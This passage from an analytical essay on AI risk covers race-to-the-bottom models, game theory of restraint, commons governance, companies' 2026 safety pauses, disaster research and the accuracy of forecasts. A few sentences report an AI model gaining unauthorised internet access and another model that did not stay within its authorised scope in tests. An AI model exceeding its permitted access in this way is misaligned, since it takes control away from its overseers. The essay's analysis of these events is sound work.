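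People have sometimes fought to keep power rather than let it drift away. English kings lost much of theirs through a civil war and a revolution, and Charles I was executed. But Charles still had an army when he resisted Parliament. Opposition to AI will be strongest while employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, which is also when the harm is hardest to see. Kulveit and colleagues argue that by the time the harm is obvious, strikes and tax revolts would have lost much of their force. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the possibility that society could deal with the problems as they emerge, but that depends on whether the problems become visible while people still have some leverage.

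Little of this argument depends on human nature. The second step is a forecast about technology, and the third and fourth are about incentives. A manager who distrusts AI and checks everything it produces may still have to adopt it if a rival uses it to halve its costs. So teaching people to check machines more carefully would not be enough to stop the process.

Weak checking of AI work could speed up this handover, though. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will compete with teams of humans and AI systems before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient, they could win even when the humans in them approve work that doesn't reflect their own values. Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both papers, but the conversation study doesn't test this link. It doesn't because a person who lets Claude write a message to their partner hasn't given up anything an institution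 needed.

Human nature matters most in the last step, which assumes that people will not act in time. They might not notice what they are losing. They might notice and not mind, and the positive ratings in Sharma and colleagues' data may be a sign of this. Or they might mind a great deal but be unable to organise. Better information would help in the first case but not in the second. In the third, people would need a way to act together before they lost the power to do so.

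## Can competitors hold back, and do societies respond to warnings?

People can keep control of AI only if someone is willing to slow down when it matters. Many pessimists assume that rivals will always cut safety to win, while many optimists assume that builders and the public will add safeguards in time. Pinker calls it "bizarre" to think that roboticists would leave out safeguards, and expects them to show the same common sense that went into food processors, table saws and cars.

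Both premises, stated this broadly, are claims about human nature, and counterexamples to either are easy to find. A more useful question is when competitors hold back and when warnings work.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pessimists' premise mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

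A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ on average. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous, so it loses ε/n on average. The gain and the loss are equal at s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

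If every team knows everyone's skill, the result depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. When the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by going below s − Δ. It would then get less than s − Δ, whereas it gets s(1 − e) if it loses, so it has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, which means that a larger lead allows more safety until that maximum is reached.

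The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a few cases and gives the probability of disaster in each.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
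| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams and a wider range of skill both reduce the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. Surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because they have less reason to take risks.

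These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with no government to intervene, and that precautions never help a team win, although customers may avoid a product they don't trust. On the other hand, they assume that teams know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, and real teams that underestimate it would take more risks.

### Two games that look alike

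Whether rivals can hold back depends on what they would gain by racing alone. In the two tables below, companies A and B each decide whether to hold back or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gets one more point by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back. Trust doesn't help, because even a company that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing.

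**Stag hunt**

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The name comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Here neither company wants to race if the other holds back. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. Both may still race, but only because they distrust each other.

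An outsider watching two companies race could not tell which game they were playing. The games differ partly in how dangerous the companies think racing is. Suppose a company gets 10 if it wins alone, 6 if both companies hold back, and 0 if there is a disaster. If racing while its rival holds back carries a risk of disaster r, racing is worth 10(1 − r), which is more than 6 only when r is below 40%. A company with a cautious rival would therefore be tempted to race if it put the risk at 10%, but not if it put the risk at 50%.

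If a reckless winner would probably die along with everyone else, as the most alarming predictions hold, it is harder to explain why companies would race. No company that understood the danger would want to race alone, so a company would race only if it underestimated the danger or expected others to race anyway. Coxon's warning gives both explanations, attributing ignorance to staff at OpenAI and distrust of rivals to Anthropic.

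The remedy depends on the game. In a stag hunt, reliable information about what the rival is doing may be enough. A prisoner's dilemma requires something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing. Repetition can also help, because a company may hold back now so that its rival keeps cooperating later. But that incentive disappears if the company expects self-improving AI to settle the contest for good.

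### Shared pastures, and games with real money

The best-known argument that self-interest prevents restraint is *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by the biologist Garrett Hardin. He imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gets the whole profit from it, but everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails. Hardin thought only coercion could prevent this, though people might agree to impose it on themselves.

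In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied what users of real commons had done. In the Swiss village of Törbel, rules from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, fishers drew lots for fishing spots, then moved one spot along each day so everyone got a turn at the best ones. Cheating was easy to catch because the fisher whose turn it was would be there to see it.

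Ostrom also studied failures, including two other Turkish fisheries, and looked for what the lasting arrangements had in common. In these, it was clear who had the right to use the resource. The rules suited local conditions, and most users could help to change them. Someone monitored both the resource and the users, penalties started small and grew with repeated offences, and there was a cheap way to settle disputes. The state let the users organise, and large systems had several layers of organisation. Ostrom chose many of her cases because they had lasted, so they cannot show how often communities succeed, but they do refute the claim that users of a commons always ruin it. Hardin wrote in 1998 that he should have limited his argument to an "unmanaged" commons.

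Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of penalties. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put people in groups of four and gave each of them 20 tokens per round. Each token paid into a common project returned 0.4 tokens to every member, so paying in one token cost the giver 0.6 and gave the other three a total of 1.2. Without fines, contributions shrank over ten rounds until most people paid in little or nothing. When members could spend their own money to fine others, contributions rose, coming close to the maximum in groups that kept the same members.

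Contributions decline without fines even though not everyone is selfish. Urs Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr found in 2001 that about half of their participants would give more if others gave more, while roughly 30% gave nothing regardless. The conditional givers stop when they see others taking advantage of them. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter compared 16 groups of participants around the world and found that the option to punish increased cooperation much less in some groups, including those in Athens and Muscat, where people often fined generous members as well.

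These experiments used students and small sums of money, but they count against both sweeping views of human nature, because the same people cooperated or stopped cooperating as the rules changed.

### Which conditions hold in AI?

The leading AI developers are few, know one another well and compete repeatedly, which should make it easier for them to hold back together. It is harder to say which developers an agreement would need to include. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the American companies agreed to slow down together, they would lose part of that lead to developers outside the agreement.

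Monitoring between AI companies is weak. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. In the race model, a company that learns how close its rivals are may take more risks. But without such information, nobody can check whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

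*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a form of monitoring that reveals less to competitors. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026 without waiting for others. Amodei adds that some useful agreements between companies face legal obstacles and need the government's support, so Ostrom's condition that users must be free to organise is not fully met.

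AI development differs from Törbel most in who bears the damage. Villagers who overgrazed their pasture would have run short of grass themselves, whereas much of the harm from a badly tested AI system would fall on people who have no say in the company's decisions. One careless AI company might also cause a catastrophe, while one greedy herdsman damages a pasture only slightly. If six companies each had an independent 95% chance of keeping to an agreement, the chance that all six did would be only 74%.

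Agreement between states is even harder. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. He rejects a halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. In the race model's terms, enmity is high. The two governments have agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, which is a much smaller step than letting each other inspect their training runs.

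### What the companies did in 2026

In February, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in the race model behaves in much the same way, taking only as much care as its lead allows.

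Political pressure also weakened a government measure. A draft presidential order in May would have given the American government 90 days to review powerful new models. The version President Trump signed in June allowed 30, after what PPC Land (2026) describes as industry pushback. Meanwhile, Anthropic was restricting its Mythos model to trusted partners, though it had just added 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026).

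Restraint became more common after the July break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei's September essay called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, as the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* had. That month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because one of them had gained unauthorised access to the internet. It resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), only 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

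By 30 November Anthropic had gone further and postponed the start of training for its next model from November to at least January, to improve security and alignment. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable.

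These decisions show that rivals sometimes hold back, but they are weak evidence that rivals will do so when they have a lot to lose. A six-week delay is substantial if the nearest competitor is three months behind, but the company may still be ahead afterwards. Nobody has yet seen a leading developer accept a delay that it expected would make it lose the lead. The announcements also come from the companies themselves, which have reputations to protect.

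Anthropic's own proposals suggest how much competition limits the company. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants a law imposing an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days on much more capable models, at least four times as long as the one his company has adopted alone. Part of the difference may be caution about an untested procedure, since he describes the voluntary measures as experiments. But the difference is also what one would expect from a conditional cooperator. He argues that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public. OpenAI makes a similar case in a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, saying that shared standards would keep more cautious developers from falling behind.

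Amodei also thinks that competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He recalls that after a few had done so, those companies almost always became more interested in that practice, but his recollection is the evidence for this. If recruits and customers reward safety, they reduce the gain from racing while others hold back and can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races to lead on safety also induces others to race, and that this is not worthwhile if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field.

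The strongest joint commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, a voluntary agreement between Trump and six American technology companies. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not a law, and it sets up no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

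The companies have since added deadlines to the accord. On 3 December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is now closer to meeting Ostrom's condition on monitoring, but it still lacks her graduated penalties. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, penalties stopped cooperation from decaying.

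### Panic is rare, and disbelief is common

If companies do not restrain themselves, the public may force them to, but only if it responds sensibly to danger. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli, who co-founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963, spent decades showing that crowds seldom trample one another to escape a disaster. He found that people flee in panic mainly when they think they are about to be trapped and cannot count on anyone else. More often they look for their families and help strangers.

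Later research supports him. John Drury and colleagues (2009) collected accounts from survivors of the London bombings of July 2005, many of whom had been stuck underground in dark, smoke-filled trains. The survivors described people helping one another far more often than acting selfishly. These accounts leave out the people who died, and survivors may prefer to remember kindness, but researchers have found the same pattern in many kinds of disaster.

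Officials often expect panic anyway. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess use "elite panic" to describe leaders who fear that the public will panic, cause panic, or panic themselves. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, officials repeated stories of murder and rape among evacuees that turned out to be mostly false. The mayor ordered police to switch from rescue work to stopping looters. A government that expects the public to panic about AI has a motive to hide an incident, and hiding it would delay the response.

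People respond to warnings with disbelief more often than with panic. In October 1985 scientists in Colombia published a map showing that mudflows from the volcano Nevado del Ruiz could bury the town of Armero. The volcano erupted on 13 November, and more than 20,000 people died, most of them in Armero, which had not been evacuated.

Warnings also fail inside organisations. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching, because cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected. Earlier flights had come back with damaged seals, and NASA had taken their safe return as a sign that the damage was acceptable. A near miss can therefore make people less careful. Amodei worries that the Hugging Face incident could have this effect,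 because nobody was hurt and he thinks that makes it easy to dismiss.

This research is only partly reassuring about AI. It shows that people cooperate when a danger is visible and close and they know what to do. Regulating an industry requires a different kind of cooperation, in which legislators act before most people have felt any harm and against the wishes of rich companies.

### Would an early disaster bring protection?

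Pinker's examples show that safeguards can arrive very late. American law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, when more than 50,000 people a year were dying on the country's roads. In 1999 an inventor developed a brake that stops a table saw when it touches skin, but American regulators debated for more than twenty years without requiring it. Society could withstand these delays because no single accident threatened more than a few people. Pinker assumes that society can learn slowly with AI too, since he expected progress to be slow and to leave plenty of time for feedback. But Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps build its successors.

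Forecasters disagree about whether smaller AI disasters would prompt governments to act in time to prevent a larger one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked experts and superforecasters about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. Some thought such a catastrophe was less likely because smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules first. Others were not convinced. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt.

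The forecasters also disagreed about what existing restraint means. Those who expected governments to restrict an AI release soon took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected restrictions later thought voluntary restraint would take the place of government action. If the second group is right, the pauses of 2026 could delay the binding rules that Amodei and OpenAI say they want.

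Governments can act quickly. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. But the government acted after the models' release, and the order could work only because Anthropic controls access to them. Such an order would not work for a model that thousands of people had already downloaded, because nobody can recall those copies.

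The computer scientist Stephen Casper thinks these downloadable models and poorly protected commercial ones are among the most likely sources of a first AI-enabled terrorist disaster. He co-wrote a "pre-mortem" on such an attack, which he discusses in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. It is meant to help prevent the attack or, if that fails, to speed up an informed response so that it doesn't happen again. The second aim assumes that people can survive the first disaster and identify AI's part in it.

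It also assumes that societies respond before the means of doing harm spread. Casper estimates that downloadable models trail the most advanced closed ones by about six months. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July 2026, and the accord's signatories have until the end of January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place. Even if they meet that deadline, their voluntary response will have taken more than six months.

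## What past predictions of technological harm can tell us

How soon a disaster is likely determines whether a response that takes more than six months is too slow. One way to estimate that is to count how often similar things have happened before. Suppose a city asks a forecaster whether its new railway tunnel will go over budget. She looks up 50 earlier tunnels and finds that 35 did. The 50 tunnels are her reference class, the past cases she treats as similar enough to this one, and 70% is the base rate. She then adjusts the 70% for whatever is unusual about the new tunnel, such as very soft ground.

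Choosing the class is the hardest step, because every event belongs to many classes. The tunnel is also a public project, one of this city's projects and one of its contractor's jobs, and each class may have a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A tunnel forecaster can check which class has given the best predictions so far, but nobody can do that for an AI catastrophe, because none has ever happened. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no suitable class exists for it.

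### One rule, three answers

An event that has never occurred can still have a probability above zero. In the 18th century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating that probability. If an event has occurred in s of n trials, its chance of occurring in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The RAND Forecasting Initiative still uses the rule to turn counts of past events into forecasts.

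Suppose an event that has never happened has the same unknown chance f of happening each year, and that we considered every value of f between 0 and 1 equally plausible before looking at the record. The chance of n years without the event is (1 − f)ⁿ, which averages ∫₀¹ (1 − f)ⁿ df = 1/(n + 1) over all values of f. The average chance of n + m years without it is likewise 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), the chance that n years without the event are followed by m more. The chance of at least one event in those m years is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

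The table applies this formula to an AI catastrophe in the next ten years.

| Counting starts with | Years without the event | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Early farming societies | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| The first AI research | 70 | 12% |
| Chatbots | 4 | 67% |

All three rows use the same fact, that no AI catastrophe has happened, and each has a flaw. The first row treats thousands of years without computers as evidence that AI is safe. The second is better, but for most of those 70 years AI systems could do little more than play board games or sort data, so they could not have caused a catastrophe. The third includes only systems somewhat like today's, but four years is very little evidence. Most of its 67% comes from the assumption about f, because the formula gives 10/11, or 91%, with no record at all, and four years without a catastrophe only reduce that to 67%.

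That assumption has long drawn criticism. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) names the philosopher John Venn and the economist John Maynard Keynes among those who ridiculed the rule. If every value of f is equally plausible, anything has a 50% chance of happening in its first year. For this reason, the online post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events. Another post, *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession*, objects that the assumption makes a rate between 0 and 0.0001 no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many things happen only in rare circumstances. Laplace used the rule to calculate odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day, but Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that anyone who understands the physics of the Sun has much better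 information than a count of sunrises.

The result also depends on the unit of time. With no record, the rule gives a 50% chance of the event in the first year if we count in years, but 12/13, or 92%, if we count the same year in months. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) corrects this with a formula that gives m/(n + m) for an event that has never happened, whatever the unit. The three answers become 0.1%, 12.5% and 71%, so they still depend on the choice of starting date.

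It also doesn't change the assumption that the yearly chance stays constant. If AI systems become more capable every year, quiet years in the past are weaker evidence about the next ten. If safeguards improve faster than the systems do, even the second row may be too high. Choosing a starting date means deciding which past years resemble the coming ones, and that requires knowledge about AI that the rule doesn't provide.

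### A new technology or a new species?

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt includes catastrophes of every kind to avoid a count of zero. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and found seventeen events that each killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

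Steinhardt found that catastrophes ten times as deadly were roughly a tenth as frequent. On that basis, an event that kills 10% of humanity has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, or 5% over 25 years. At that rate we would expect only about one such event since 1500, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve relating deadliness to frequency. Steinhardt does not extend the curve to an event that kills everyone, but doing so would give a chance of 0.02% a year, or about 2% a century. The forum post *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits 111 types of distribution to records of war deaths and gets "astronomically low" annual probabilities of extinction. War is only one of Steinhardt's hazards, but neither set of records includes anything close to an extinction, so both results depend on extending a curve far beyond the data.

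In the historical records, catastrophes seem to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Even famines do, though better farming should have made them rarer. Steinhardt suspects that chroniclers missed many earlier catastrophes. The period since about 1960 has been unusually calm, and he cannot tell how long that will last.

To adjust the base rate for AI, Steinhardt asks what past catastrophes had in common. Many involved either a coordinated group of people seeking land or power, or something that spreads by copying itself, such as a new disease. AI systems can copy themselves, adapt quickly to new data and probably learn to coordinate, so he expects them to raise the risk. No earlier technology has caused a catastrophe by his definition, which he counts in AI's favour. On balance he adds 10 percentage points to the 5% base rate over 25 years, so two thirds of his 15% total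 comes from his judgement about AI rather than from counting past catastrophes.

He also looks at the extinction of other species. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, around 34% of mammals died out, compared with roughly 4% expected at the usual rate. Outside islands, human hunters were probably the main cause, with a changing climate contributing. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) uses the arrival of a more capable species as one of several reference classes for superhuman AI and combines them in a weighted average. But Freitas Groff chose some of the weights by intuition, so averaging does not remove the reference class problem.

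Earlier technologies offer almost no precedent for a global catastrophe, but newly arrived species have caused many extinctions, so the precedents for AI depend on which group it is classed with. Koçak and colleagues found a similar disagreement between optimists, who tend to see AI as an artefact, and pessimists, who see it as a process that its makers do not fully control. Counting more past cases will not settle the disagreement, but evidence about how AI systems behave might, because it could help show which group they resemble.

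### Three predictions that misjudged people

Past predictions can also show which assumptions about people tend to fail. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes. He doubted that India could feed 200 million more people by 1980. Terrible famines did occur in the 1970s, including one in Bangladesh, but none on that scale. In Steinhardt's data, the last famine to kill at least 0.1% of humanity ended in 1961.

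Ehrlich assumed that people would go on having large families until hunger stopped them. The average woman had about five children at the time and has fewer than two and a half today. Parents had fewer children as more children survived, girls spent longer at school and contraception became available. He also underestimated how quickly farmers would adopt better crops. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

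In 1995 the political scientist John DiIulio warned that the United States would soon face a wave of "superpredators", boys who would kill without hesitation or remorse. He relied partly on a calculation by another political scientist, James Q. Wilson, who expected the country to have a million more teenagers aged 14 to 17 by the end of the decade. Half would be boys, and earlier research suggested that 6% of boys became repeat offenders, so Wilson predicted 30,000 more "muggers, killers, and thieves". The number of teenagers rose as expected, but the juvenile arrest rate for murder fell by more than two thirds between 1993 and 2000.

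The prediction wrongly assumed that a fixed 6% of boys would become violent. That share depends on circumstances. Criminologists still argue about why youth violence fell, but the crack cocaine trade and the spread of handguns contributed greatly to its earlier rise, and both changed. By the time the prediction proved wrong, many states had made it easier to try children as adults. In 2012, DiIulio joined other scholars in telling the Supreme Court that the predictions had been wrong.

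Predictions that AI will lead to deliberate mass harm can use the same calculation, multiplying a population by the share of people who are dangerous. DiIulio's mistake is a good reason not to treat that share as constant, though it doesn't show that the share is small. The share could fall, or it could rise if a first attack inspired imitators.

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 had them. Today nine do. Many more, including West Germany, Japan and Sweden, could have built a bomb. The warning depended on the false premise that states able to acquire such a powerful weapon would generally do so. Some relied on an ally's weapons instead, some faced opposition at home, and most eventually signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. South Africa built six bombs and then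 dismantled them.

This case is more encouraging for people who hope governments can restrain AI. But a nuclear programme needs rare materials and large facilities that inspectors can find, while a copied AI model leaves much less to inspect.

### Harms that people missed or denied

The pessimists were right about leaded petrol, and a list of past predictions that left out such cases would make every new warning look foolish. General Motors and its partners began selling leaded petrol in 1923 because lead compounds stopped engines from knocking. Several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning the following year. At a government conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead from exhaust fumes would harm people so gradually that the fuel would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. A committee of experts found no good grounds for a ban.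 The United States did not complete its ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

Defenders of leaded gasoline assumed that serious harm would be obvious and that society would then respond. For decades, neither assumption held. The damage was spread across millions of people, and the companies that profited from lead funded much of the research into its safety.

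Sometimes nobody gives a warning. In 1937 an American government committee published *Technological Trends and National Policy*, a long study of which inventions would matter and how they would affect society. It dealt sensibly with television, synthetic rubber and the mechanical cotton picker, but missed nuclear energy and the computer. Eight years later the United States destroyed two cities with nuclear weapons. The committee could hardly have extended a trend in nuclear power, because chemists did not discover fission until the end of 1938. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, warn that forecasters who rely only on historical data can be surprised by rapid developments like this.

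### How accurate technology forecasts have been

To learn how often forecasters are right, researchers need to collect many forecasts, not just the famous cases, and check as many as they can. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes one of the largest attempts. In 2012 the Tauri Group, a consultancy working for the American defence department, extracted 2,279 technology forecasts from 300 documents and was able to verify 1,055.

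*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method used and how far ahead the forecast looked made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, did better than qualitative ones. Forecasts based on expert opinion were the most likely to name events that happened, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when. The experts' success may be partly due to their choosing events that were bound to happen eventually.

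In that study, a forecast succeeded if its timing was off by no more than 30% of its time horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be three years early or late. About 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, according to *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018).

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) used the same test on 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, including forecasts about population and the economy. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

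| Method | Forecasts checked | Source documents | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending measured trends | 80 | 3 | 48% |
| Describing trends without numbers | 37 | 1 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 5 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 4 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 2 | 16% |

The 16% for experts is weaker evidence against them than it looks, because all but one of those forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. One of its forecasts was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942.

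Mullins found that the success rate did not decline for longer-range forecasts. Forecasts for ten years ahead succeeded 34% of the time, and those for more than 20 years ahead 36%. This seems to conflict with the sharp drop that Fye and colleagues found, though the two studies used different documents and subjects. Longer-range forecasts can also miss by more years and still count as successes. A 30-year forecast, for example, can be off by nine years.

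Mullins concluded that forecasts did better than uninformed guessing for every time frame and method. Open Philanthropy, a research funder, commissioned the study, but its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* questions that comparison. We can't say how impressive a success rate of one third is without knowing how difficult each forecast was. A forecaster can score well by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will still exceed five billion in ten years.

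Most old forecasts also came without a probability, so it is hard to tell whether the forecasters knew how unreliable they were. A partial exception is *The Year 2000* (1967), in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 likely innovations and wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. A panel of eight experts later judged about 45% of the 100 accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, though he admits that their wording leaves some doubt about what they expected. Their failures included human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining, but about 80% of their forecasts on computers and communications were correct. *Assessing Kurzweil*, a review of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions, similarly calls him an acceptable forecaster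 who was very poor at judging his own accuracy.

Kott and Perconti are more positive about long-range forecasts. They took 81 predictions about military technology in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to assess them. The predictions were quite accurate overall. But a technology counted as soon as someone had tested a working system or offered it for sale, even if no army had adopted it.

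That test makes sense for forecasts of technology, but these reviews mostly check whether a predicted capability arrives, so they reveal little about dystopian predictions as a whole. Someone could be right that superhuman AI will arrive and still be wrong about what it, or the people who use it, would do. The reviews do give a reason to be especially suspicious of predicted dates. If experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when, the end-of-decade deadline may be the least reliable part of Coxon's warning about superhuman systems.

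### Warnings that worked

A prediction of harm can fail because people believed it and acted. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the gases. NASA scientists calculated in 2009 that, without such controls, two thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. Instead it is slowly recovering. Anyone who looked only at the outcome might count Molina and Rowland's warning as a false alarm.

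The "millennium bug" is harder to judge. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. When little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people decided the danger had been hype. Countries that had spent much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, which suggests some of the spending was unnecessary. However, these countries benefited from software that manufacturers elsewhere had already repaired.

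Counting prevented disasters as false alarms makes the base rate too low. Suppose that 30 of 100 warnings would come true if everyone ignored them, and that people act on 20 of those 30 and prevent the harm. A historian who counts only the ten disasters that happened will conclude that such warnings are right 10% of the time. But someone deciding whether to act on the next warning needs to know how often warnings come true when ignored, which is 30%.

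Only some failed predictions can be excused on the grounds that the warning helped prevent the harm. The ozone warning has good evidence behind it because scientists could measure the damage before governments stopped it. Kennedy has a reasonable claim too, since he was describing what might happen if efforts to control nuclear weapons failed. Ehrlich has a much weaker one, because he said that no emergency programme could prevent the famines. DiIulio can't claim that his warning turned youth violence around, because the murder arrest rate was already falling when he published it.

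### Survivors and famous mistakes

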